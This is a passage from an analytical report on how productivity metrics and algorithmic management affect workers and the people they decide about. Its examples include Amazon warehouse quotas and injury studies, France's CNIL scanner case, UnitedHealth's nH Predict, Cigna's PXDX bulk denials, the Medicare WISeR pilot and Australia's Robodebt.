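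Value capture differs from coercion because it changes what a person wants. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* defines social power as the ability to get someone to do what they would otherwise prefer not to do, and gives the example of a thug with a club demanding a wallet. The victim still wants to keep the wallet, and will keep it if the thug drops the club. If the warehouse abolished its quota, a picker who had obeyed only out of fear would slow down for the heavy goods, but a captured picker would still try for 90 and feel ashamed of 85. A quota could both coerce and capture the same person.

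Nguyen uses the *US News and World Report* ranking of American law schools to distinguish responding to incentives from changing one's values, relying on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Some schools had concentrated on serving poor communities or on activism, which the ranking formula did not count. Schools that fell in the ranking lost donations and applicants, so most of those with distinctive missions gave them up. Their administrators were responding to incentives and may have kept their old values. But many applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake and stopped asking what kind of legal education would suit them.

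The evidence on applicants comes largely from their online discussions, which make it hard to tell their motives apart. Employers look at the rankings too, so an applicant who follows them may be making a sensible career choice. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a somewhat clearer case because no concrete reward depended on a country's position. The committee behind it published long warnings that the ranking was a gross simplification, but governments still became very eager to rise in it. They may still have wanted the prestige.

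People can choose value capture for good reasons. They buy step counters and language apps because they expect the points to motivate them, and someone who finally learns Spanish this way has more control over their life than before. Nguyen takes such cases seriously, does not claim that value capture is always harmful, and remains undecided about whether it violates autonomy. Nguyen's main argument is that an institution's metrics fit individuals poorly. A large institution needs measures that staff in different places can apply in the same way and add together, so it strips out local detail. England once measured land in *hides*, a hide being enough to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only people who knew the area could judge its size. A distant official could manage acres much more easily, but acreage doesn't show whether the land will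 feed anyone. Nguyen argues that people who adopt an institution's metric as a value lose the same kind of detail, along with the chance to adjust the value as they learn what suits them.

This argument depends on people already having better standards than the metric. A careless examiner who came to care about the office's accuracy rate might well improve, and so might the claimants' chances. Speed metrics look riskier because they often leave out the reason the job exists. Capture also weakens two of the remedies that the four premises suggest, removing the penalty and offering an appeal. Neither does much for an examiner who now believes that good work means closing files quickly.

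### Efficiency as the standard of judgment

The fear that a measure of efficiency will become people's idea of what is good also appears in religious teaching. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching) published in May, Leo XIV (2026) took up what his predecessor Francis had called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of settling private, social and economic questions only by "the logic of efficiency, control and profit". He wrote that when technology becomes the standard for judging everything, it begins to determine what matters and what people can discard (paras. 92–94). He accepted that AI and robotics can serve human development, but worried that technical progress without moral progress would lead people to judge one another mainly by the results they produce.

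In paragraphs 101 and 102, he acknowledged AI's clear gains in efficiency but warned that institutions that adopt it quickly and uncritically risk handing decisions about jobs, credit, public services or a person's reputation to systems incapable of compassion, mercy, forgiveness or hope that people can change. He added that when a decision looks neutral and objective, the people it excludes find it harder to object. He argued that AI cannot be morally neutral, because every tool embodies choices through what it "measures, ignores and optimizes".

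*Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, calls the technology "inherently neutral". It accepts that many employers have used algorithmic management to increase speed and throughput and cut costs, and that workers have suffered as a result. It blames this on what the systems optimise and who makes that choice, and proposes designing them to optimise for workers' interests too.

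Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for both a mathematical method and the program built on it. A method that finds the cheapest staff rota can also find the one with the longest rest periods, if someone gives it a different formula. CEPS is right that the method favours neither. But a hospital runs a program with a particular formula, data and default settings that somebody chose, and a nurse who has to work two night shifts in a row because of those choices has good reason to deny that the program is neutral. Kellogg and colleagues make a similar point about power when they say that employers often build these systems around their own interests.

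There is still disagreement over whether a better objective would be enough. Suppose a call centre replaces its target for calls per hour with a score for courtesy. Customers may get better service, but the centre controls its operators as much as before if they had no part in choosing the score, cannot afford to leave and have nobody to tell about an abusive caller. CEPS partly addresses this by asking for workers to take part in the design, which bears on premise 3. Leo XIV went further, asking that someone answer for each decision and that the people affected be able to understand and contest it, which bears on premise 4.

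The encyclical offers moral reasoning and does not compare the outcomes of human and automated decisions. Human officials can also be merciless, and some show mercy mainly to people like themselves. The encyclical objects to efficiency only when it is treated as the sole or ultimate standard. A benefits office could accept all of this reasoning and still try to halve its waiting times, since a claimant facing eviction needs a decision that is both quick and humane.

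## What speed targets have done in workplaces

Whether software controls workers depends on what managers do with its figures, so counting the firms that own such software is only a start.

### How common the tools are

The widest survey of managers comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its paper *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises answers from more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. According to *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned them between June and August 2024 about workplaces with at least 20 people.

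Each manager answered questions about 15 uses of software. These covered instructing workers (such as allocating shifts), monitoring them (such as tracking how fast they work) and evaluating them (such as setting targets). The OECD counted a firm as an adopter if it had at least one of the 15. By that measure, 90 per cent of American firms had adopted algorithmic management, against an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. The American and European rates are fairly similar, but firms differ more in what they use the software for.

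| Firms using software to... | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| instruct, monitor or evaluate workers (any of the 15 uses) | 90% | 79% |
| track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| monitor the content or tone of calls, emails or conversations | 55% | 6% |
| reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| show staff a performance leaderboard | about 50% | 7% |
| sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |

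According to Stan, the OECD attributes the gap to regulation. That is plausible, but a single survey of six countries cannot separate the effect of the law from that of management habits, or from differences in how managers in each country answer questionnaires. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools, and some may have counted generously. The figure for sanctions also does not show that software punishes anyone by itself, because a manager who writes warnings from a computer's list of slow workers could also have answered yes.

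Sixty per cent of managers told the OECD that the software improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and freedom to decide. Yet nearly two-thirds of those who used it had seen at least one problem. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28 per cent), followed by decisions whose logic managers couldn't follow and poor protection of workers' health (27 per cent each). American managers tended to think the software reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers more often thought it had no effect on bias or increased it. These are managers' opinions, and managers are not the best judges of whether their own decisions have improved.

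Almost two-thirds of the firms consulted workers about the software. A laboratory experiment in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) suggests that such consultation can produce designs that both firms and workers accept.

Employees report less of this software than managers do. In *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, analysed a 2024 survey of workers across the EU. Of the employees surveyed, 19 per cent said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18 per cent that one allocated their tasks and 10 per cent that one set their hours. The OECD found monitoring tools in 67 per cent of the European firms it surveyed. The figures are compatible because a firm may monitor only one department, and some employees may not know that a program monitors them.

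In Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), an EU opinion poll, 62 per cent of respondents viewed robots and AI at work positively. But 72 per cent wanted rules limiting automated monitoring of employees, and 77 per cent wanted workers involved in designing and adopting the technology.

### Rate and time off task at Amazon

Amazon's warehouse speed metrics have drawn more scrutiny than any other employer's. The most detailed account is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), written by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee under its chairman, Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of the company. Over 18 months, the staff interviewed 135 people and gathered more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers. Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. The interviews are good evidence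 that particular things happened, but they cannot show how common those things were, because workers with a grievance had more reason to come forward.

The committee's staff describe three metrics. The first, *rate*, is the number of tasks a worker completes in an hour. Workers who sealed small items into envelopes reported an expected rate of 600 an hour, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. That is one every six seconds. The second, *takt time*, is the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to keep that average at 13 seconds or less, including any time he spent stretching, going to the toilet or waiting for someone to fix a machine. At that pace he would scan about 2,500 items in nine working hours. To make up for a ten-minute trip to the toilet, he would have to save a quarter of a second on each item, which he might hardly notice, but an hour's breakdown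 would require saving nearly a second and a half on each.

The third metric covers inactivity. Amazon told the committee that *unknown idle time* builds up when a worker is inactive at a workstation, or logged out of it for at least 30 minutes in total, without a valid reason. More than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift counts as *time off task*.

Amazon has repeatedly said that it has no fixed quotas. It told the committee in its published reply that its expectations follow what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for things like the season. But workers can lose their jobs for falling short, which makes the expected level a quota even if it changes from week to week. The company's software compares each eligible worker's weekly performance with that of colleagues doing the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5 per cent may face discipline. In a warehouse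 with 400 eligible pickers, 20 will be in that group every week, even if all 400 work a tenth faster.

In 2020, at least, the software picked out only those in the bottom group who were also working at half the expected rate or less. That would spare most of the 20 in a warehouse where people work at similar speeds. The committee's staff could not establish whether this second condition still applies. Amazon told them that it dismisses very few people this way.

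An earlier dispute concerned who decides to fire workers. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019), an article in The Verge, published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon acknowledged that the company had fired "hundreds" of workers. The documents showed about 300 dismissals for low productivity at a single warehouse in roughly a year. *Amazon workers can be fired by computers* (Newshub, 2019) quotes the lawyer's statement that the system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" about quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". Newshub, a New Zealand broadcaster, multiplied the 300 or so dismissals by Amazon's dozens of other warehouses to suggest thousands of dismissals, but that is a guess based on one warehouse.

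Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers* reports that Amazon denied that computers were firing people and said that supervisors could override the process. Software can draft every dismissal without consulting anyone, even if a supervisor has the power to cancel it. The protection this gives pickers depends on how often supervisors use that power, and Amazon gave no figure.

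In 2021 Amazon changed how it calculated time off task. Dave Clark, who then ran its consumer business, wrote that the metric was mainly for revealing faults in software and equipment, and secondarily for identifying underperforming staff. Amazon said in a company blog post that it would average the time over a longer period to get "more signal and less noise". Business Insider noted that Clark did not specify the period. Averaging protects people from a single bad day. A picker who loses an hour to a broken scanner on Monday and no time during the rest of a five-day week averages 12 minutes a day. But averaging does not help someone with a medical condition who needs an extra 12 minutes every day, because their average is the same over any period.

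Supervisors did sometimes ask for reasons. The committee obtained a spreadsheet of warnings. In one case, an employee in Washington state had 48 minutes of unknown idle time on 22 December 2023 and explained that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, in a building of a million square feet, checked that the toilet had been open, and issued a written warning for the other 34. The machine did not act alone, since a person with authority heard the explanation. But the manager treated the idle minutes as something to be explained away one by one, and never asked whether the employee had done a reasonable day's work.

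### Pace and injury

The committee's staff argue that this pressure injures people. They calculated from federal records that in each year from 2017 to 2023 the injury rate at Amazon's warehouses was nearly double the rate at warehouses run by other companies. In 2023 Amazon's rate was 31 per cent above the industry average. This gap is smaller because Amazon is so large that its own injuries raise the average.

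Amazon rejects the comparison. Because its larger warehouses average 1,400 employees, it compares them with others that have more than 1,000. It also points out that between 2019 and 2023 its rate of recordable injuries (those that need more than first aid) fell by 28 per cent, and its rate of injuries that made a worker miss at least a day fell by 75 per cent. Deliveries got faster in the same years, and the company argues that injury rates should have risen if speed caused injuries.

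That argument confuses the speed of deliveries with the speed at which pickers work. Amazon says that deliveries got faster because it moved products closer to customers and cut out steps, neither of which requires pickers to work faster. The company's trend is therefore weak evidence about what happens when they have to. The committee's comparison shows only a correlation between Amazon's speed targets and its higher injury rate, because Amazon also differs from other warehouse companies in its robots, its products and how it records injuries.

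In 2020 an Amazon team working on Project Soteria studied 42 factors that might affect injuries, using data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. The pandemic had created something like an experiment, because in March 2020 Amazon stopped disciplining people for slowness and offered unlimited unpaid leave. Injuries dropped steeply, and the team concluded that both changes had helped. It estimated that every 15 additional hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 per cent. In some facilities it also found that a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness, and it suspected that fear of dismissal made people hurry.

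The experiment was messy because the pandemic changed much else in the same weeks. Amazon stopped both monitoring rates and punishing low ones, and warehouse managers who could no longer write people up for slowness issued more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety. The doubled risk after a warning may also partly reflect injuries that came before it, if people with sore backs slowed down, received a warning and only later reported the injury.

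According to the committee's staff, senior leaders refused to keep the two policies and asked for ideas that would not hurt productivity or on-time delivery. The team then calculated that Amazon could raise pickers' pace from 282 items an hour to as many as 341 without more injuries, but only with several other changes, including full staffing and over 600 per cent more unpaid time off. The committee saw no sign that Amazon adopted the plan. Amazon did narrow the group facing discipline from the slowest 5 per cent to the slowest 3 per cent in October 2020, but later widened it again.

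In 2022 the company had a second team, called Core AI, check the work. Its economists and engineers disputed that speed caused injuries and found that faster workers were hurt less often. Those who averaged 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, a trait it called "frailty".

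The two findings are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. A nimble picker might handle 250 items an hour with a yearly injury risk of 4 per cent, while a less practised one handles 100 with a risk of 8 per cent. If a manager presses each of them to handle 20 more, and each one's risk rises by a percentage point, the faster picker is still the safer of the two. Comparing different workers at one moment therefore cannot show what pressure does to either of them. Core AI acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time and that some people may have been slow because they were already hurt. It also acknowledged that it had no data on the rates workers were told to reach, which is the most serious of these gaps for a question about targets.

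Amazon calls Soteria flawed and says it never used the study. It also cites a case in Washington state, where the labour department had accused it of exposing workers to ergonomic hazards. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw out the citations because the department had not proved that the pace of work was hazardous, and Amazon won again on appeal. This counts against any confident claim that Amazon's pace causes injuries, but it does not show that the pace is safe.

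Other internal trials concerned repetition. According to O'Donovan and Gurley's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, a project called Elderwand put the safe limit for one job at 1,940 movements a shift. Amazon did not impose the limit, and says that its trial of forced breaks had no effect on injuries. In a trial of job rotation at a Washington warehouse in the spring of 2021, managers moved pickers to a different task for at least a quarter of each shift, and injuries to muscles and joints fell by half. The average rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. One site over three months is weak evidence, but safety and speed seem to have been complements there, in the sense used in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, once workers had time to adjust. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made the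 programme permanent.

### The scanner case in France

French regulators approached Amazon's metrics through privacy law, which let them object to the measurement itself without having to prove an injury. In December 2023 the country's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) sets out its objections to three indicators that the company derived from workers' handheld scanners:

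- "Stow Machine Gun" recorded an error when someone shelving goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" recorded scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The first indicator is unusual because it flags work that is too fast. Amazon used it to catch careless shelving, so it countered the pressure that a speed target creates. The CNIL still considered it excessive to watch workers so closely, and objected that the other two indicators could require them to justify even a short pause. It accepted that Amazon's business and its high performance targets could justify the scanner system itself. But the company kept every indicator on every worker for 31 days, and the CNIL thought that live data and weekly totals would have been enough for coaching and planning.

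Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the judges found all three indicators lawful. They reasoned that the machine-gun indicator did not set a required working speed, and that the idle-time indicator did not flag short pauses. They also described the latency indicator more narrowly than the CNIL had, as covering only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks. But they agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had failed to show why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days, and called this serious negligence.

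The result of the case is closer to the imaginary warehouse than to either side's rhetoric. A supervisor can use a live figure to notice that a picker is stuck, and a planner can use a weekly average. A month-old record of one person's nine-minute pause is much harder to put to helpful use. The case settles what an employer may record in France, but not how the recording affects people, because neither the regulator nor the court measured stress or injuries.

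### Stress and performance across many workplaces

Amazon is an unusual employer. Eurofound's study covers conventional workplaces more generally, using a large survey designed to represent workers across the EU. Employees under algorithmic management reported higher demands of almost every kind, with the largest differences in workload, time pressure and emotional strain. They were also more likely to say that performance targets determined how quickly they worked. Eurofound defines *job strain* as demands that exceed the resources a person has to meet them, such as autonomy and support. Job strain was more common under all three kinds of software, most clearly with automated scheduling and performance monitoring.

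Among people whose jobs were already strained, those whose performance was monitored by software reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than the separate effects of strain and monitoring would together predict, though the extra effect was small. Automated task allocation had no such extra effect, and automated scheduling was, if anything, slightly protective. Treating all such software as one category therefore hides that monitoring seems to do the most harm.

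These are correlations. Employers may install monitoring where work was already hectic, as in transport or finance, and exhausted people may be quicker to notice that a program is watching them. In a Norwegian survey of workers published by FEPS, a Brussels think tank, Hilde Nagell also links algorithmic management to less autonomy, lower trust and more stress, but these links are also correlational. She found that whether those consequences followed seemed to depend a good deal on conditions in the workplace.

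Two meta-analyses have pooled the older research on electronic monitoring, some of which comes from experiments. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples and found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction, and −0.01, or practically zero, with performance. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples and also found more stress under monitoring and no evidence of better performance, although workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

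A correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress is small. If half of a workforce were monitored, about 55 of every 100 monitored workers would be in the more stressed half of the workforce, compared with about 45 of every 100 unmonitored workers. That is far from the misery that some Amazon workers described, but it would still affect many people if it held across a whole economy. The averages also combine many kinds of monitoring, from a camera in a laboratory to a quota that workers can be fired for missing. An average effect on performance of zero could mean that monitoring never works, or that it improves performance in some places and worsens it in others.

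### Where monitoring has helped

The best-known case in which monitoring worked comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants belonging to five American companies that installed software to detect theft by staff, such as cancelling a bill after the customer had paid in cash and keeping the money. The restaurants adopted the software at different times, so the study could compare changes at those that had just installed it with changes over the same weeks at those that had not. This design is stronger than a survey but weaker than assigning the software at random, because managers might have installed it when business was about to improve anyway.

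Theft that the software could identify fell by about 22 per cent, or only about $24 a week in each restaurant, but revenue rose by about 7 per cent, or nearly $3,000 a week. Most of this increase came from existing staff changing their behaviour rather than from the company replacing them. Pierce and colleagues thought that waiters who could no longer steal so easily had put their effort into selling instead, which would also have raised their tips. In the terms of the multitask model, the software made a harmful task less rewarding, and waiters shifted their effort to a useful one. A speed quota can do the reverse if it makes taking care less rewarding. The study is therefore strong evidence that monitoring does not always backfire, but much weaker evidence in favour of quotas.

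Call-centre software can now score what workers say as well as how long they take to say it. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment at a financial technology company whose staff telephoned borrowers about repaying loans. Some employees had their calls analysed by AI, which gave them feedback on how to improve, while others got this from human managers. The researchers also varied whether employees were told the feedback came from an AI or a person. AI feedback raised performance by about 13 per cent compared with feedback from managers. But employees who were told that it came from an AI did about 5 per cent worse than those told that it came from a person, and the drop was smaller among longer-serving employees.

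Because the researchers assigned the feedback themselves, these effects are causal, at least for that company. The AI probably did better because it could analyze every call closely, which no supervisor has time to do. However, the experiment tested coaching, and a score that can get someone fired may have different effects. The feedback also worked best when staff did not know its source, so employers must choose between making it more effective and telling staff where it came from. Employees who don't know that a program scored their calls can hardly dispute the scores.

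Hospitals have used monitoring for safety. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied hospital units where staff wore electronic badges that recorded whether they cleaned their hands when entering and leaving patients' rooms. Compliance, which here is very close to what the patient needs, rose substantially on average. But the gains faded with time, and when units switched the system off, staff cleaned their hands less often than they had before monitoring began, perhaps because they had come to see hand-washing as something they did because they were monitored.

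## What speed targets have done to decisions about patients, claimants and military targets

When a warehouse sets too fast a pace, most of the harm falls on the pickers. An official who decides claims too fast may suffer no harm, because a wrong refusal hurts a patient or claimant the official may never meet. The refusal may even save the official's employer money.

### Length of stay at UnitedHealth

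Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays a private insurer a set amount for each member. The insurer keeps more of that money if members spend less time in nursing homes, where many people recover after leaving hospital. Insurers also had reason to be suspicious of long stays, because for decades many nursing homes earned more by keeping patients longer.

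NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these stays using a program called nH Predict. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated it for the health news site STAT. A case manager enters details such as the patient's diagnosis, living situation and difficulty eating with a spoon. The program finds similar people among 6 million past patients and estimates how many days this patient will need. The case manager then recommends either more care or an end to payment, and one of NaviHealth's doctors makes the final decision.

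Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that NaviHealth scored case managers on how closely their patients' stays matched the program's estimates. The target was to stay within 3 per cent of the predicted days in 2022, and less than 1 per cent in 2023. Under the 2023 target, if the program predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their combined stays could run less than one day over. Former case managers said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Case managers also had little time, with another handling 27 patients, and 40 during one week.

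A margin of 1 per cent is very narrow for one person's caseload. Suppose each patient is predicted to need 17 days, and actual stays average 17 days with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of eight days. For a case manager with 27 patients, the predicted total is 459 days, and the actual total has a standard deviation of about 42 days, or 9 per cent. That manager would miss the target nearly half the time without approving any unnecessary days. Even with 400 patients, chance alone would cause a miss about a third of the time.

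A NaviHealth spokesperson said that the 1 per cent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several metrics, and that missing it only led supervisors to look for reasons. Chance variation nearly cancels out across a whole company, so the figure could help NaviHealth forecast its costs, just as the average picking rate helped the warehouse planner. It could still be a poor way to judge one case manager.

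The 2023 target also included short stays, which occur when a patient soon goes back to hospital or chooses to recover at home. If the unused days count towards the total, a patient who returns to hospital on day 3 of a predicted 17 improves the case manager's score by leaving 14 days to spare. In that case, the 2023 target may also have tightened the requirement less than it appears to.

The former case managers said most of their requests for longer stays failed. In 2021 employees complained that NaviHealth was ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them one doctor who kept overruling them "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its doctors to read every document. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to refuse care or giving employees incentives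 to do so. It says medical directors make the decisions and follow Medicare's criteria.

Some of the harm came before these targets. In June 2019, before UnitedHealth owned NaviHealth, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, a NaviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress herself or go to the toilet without help. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Several former employees thought the program was useful for understanding what patients needed, and blamed the way managers applied it. Treating estimates as deadlines seems to have done damage by itself, and the targets then gave case managers a personal reason to keep to them.

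Refusals also rose at an earlier stage, when patients asked to enter a facility. Insurers often require doctors to get their approval before treatment, which is called *prior authorization*. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the share of such requests that UnitedHealth's insurance arm initially refused.

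| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Post-acute care (care in a facility after a hospital stay) | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

2022 was NaviHealth's first full year managing these requests for the insurer, but the insurer told the Subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. Minutes from 2021 record that a different program produced "faster handle times" and more refusals in tests. According to the minutes, refusals rose because reviewers found evidence they had previously missed. That may be true, since software that points a nurse to the right page could expose a weak request, but checking it would require independent doctors to re-examine a sample of the refusals. An insurer may also refuse more without new software. At a competitor, Humana, the refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose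 by 54 per cent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions on how to assess such requests. The Subcommittee could not establish how far Humana used automation.

The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. A judge ruled that federal law barred several of their claims, but let them argue that the company broke contracts saying that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff who recommend post-acute care. These could show how much the length-of-stay target mattered. The court has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to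 ask to represent all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Refusals in bulk at Cigna

Cigna, another large American insurer, tracked its doctors' output. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described its PXDX system, in which an algorithm flags claims that do not match a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each illness. Company doctors then sign the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records.

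Every month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. One director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. ProPublica does not report any penalty for a low count, so the scorecard may have been a metric without a quota. The doctors hardly needed a quota to work quickly, because the system was designed to have them sign off on denials without giving them anything to read.

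Speed also changed which claims Cigna refused, because signing refusals in bulk made it profitable to refuse claims too small to be worth reviewing properly. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain test of the nervous system without looking at the patient's file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would let Cigna refuse about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. But former executives said an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 each, ordinary refusals would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna would have saved.

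Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for correctly coded claims, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. But a patient whose claim is refused still gets the bill. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, owed $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna paid only after an outside doctor reviewed the case seven months later. Cigna expected about 5 per cent of patients to appeal against a PXDX refusal.

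Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, argued that it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that having doctors review each one would make medicine more expensive. An insurer could reasonably apply a published rule about which tests it covers without having a doctor review every bill. But Cigna's letters told patients that their tests were not medically necessary and carried a doctor's signature, which implied that someone had considered their case. Most of the damage seems to have come from refusing claims on medical grounds without a medical review. Plaintiffs sued Cigna in California in July 2023, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker.

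### Paying for savings in Medicare

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely required prior authorization. On 1 January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began requiring it for more than a dozen procedures in six states. In its invitation to companies to apply, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, cites an estimate that a quarter of American health spending is wasteful. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, a November Newsweek article, that technology companies review the requests and may use AI, but a human clinician must review every refusal.

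CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* says these companies earn a share of "averted expenditures", which CMS adjusts for timeliness, accuracy and the experience of doctors and hospitals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, puts the share at up to 20 per cent. A question-and-answer sheet on Warren County's website lists some protections: a company receives only one payment per patient, pays for reviewing repeated requests, and loses its payment if the patient wins an appeal.

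A simplified example shows how these rules might work. Suppose a procedure costs $1,000, the company's share is 20 per cent and each review costs it $40. If the company approves the request, it loses $40. If it refuses and nobody objects, it makes $160. If it refuses and the patient wins an appeal, it also loses $40. The appeal rule therefore removes the profit from a wrong refusal but adds no fine. Repeated requests could be a stronger deterrent, because after four of them the company has spent $200 on five reviews and earns nothing from the refusal. CMS can also reduce an inaccurate company's pay or remove it from the pilot, so the strength of the deterrent depends heavily on how well CMS measures accuracy.

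WISeR also has a speed target, and here it worked in patients' favour. Companies were supposed to make an initial decision within three days. In February CMS told Genzeon, the company for New Jersey, that 459 cases were still awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, while Zyter blamed technical problems and a hurried start. The target gave CMS a clear standard to enforce, but a company could also have met it by quickly refusing unclear requests.

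CMS asked another company, Virtix, about "denial patterns" in Washington state. Records EFF obtained show that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the pilot's first three months. A survey of 16 hospitals in the state found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. The hospitals' association ran the survey, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay for treatment, but CMS's correspondence also mentions blank decision letters and missed deadlines. Cohen (2026) writes for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records include reports of harm to patients. Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed.

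Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the WISeR pilot's first six months. Compared with other states, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent and other targeted services by about 20 per cent. Services outside the pilot showed no significant change, so WISeR probably caused the fall. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use of services* acknowledges that the study could not determine whether patients had needed the treatment. Some of the injections avoided may have been useless, but some people in pain may have given up or still been waiting for treatment.

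The early delays resulted more from a rushed launch than from a speed target, and the released letters contain little information about what the AI contributed. The payment formula is a policy choice and will remain a concern even if the companies clear their backlogs. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

### Robodebt

Australia's government had little need to hurry its officials, because it had removed much of their work. The scheme known as Robodebt ran from 2015 until late 2019 and sought to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave a total for a longer period. When those records did not match the income a person had reported, officers could previously ask employers for payslips, but under Robodebt the department asked the recipient to explain the difference. If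 the recipient did not reply or could not find old payslips, software spread the total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

Averaging income over a year can create a false debt. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The software spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and treats the person as having earned A$1,000 in each. If the rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real ones), the person appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each fortnight on benefits. The department would demand A$5,850 from someone who had reported everything honestly.

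By the end of 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many cases as its officers had once handled in a year. Ministers and senior officials had also committed to a savings figure, because the 2015 budget included more than A$1 billion in expected savings from the wider crackdown. An officer who stopped to check payslips would have raised fewer debts and put those savings at risk.

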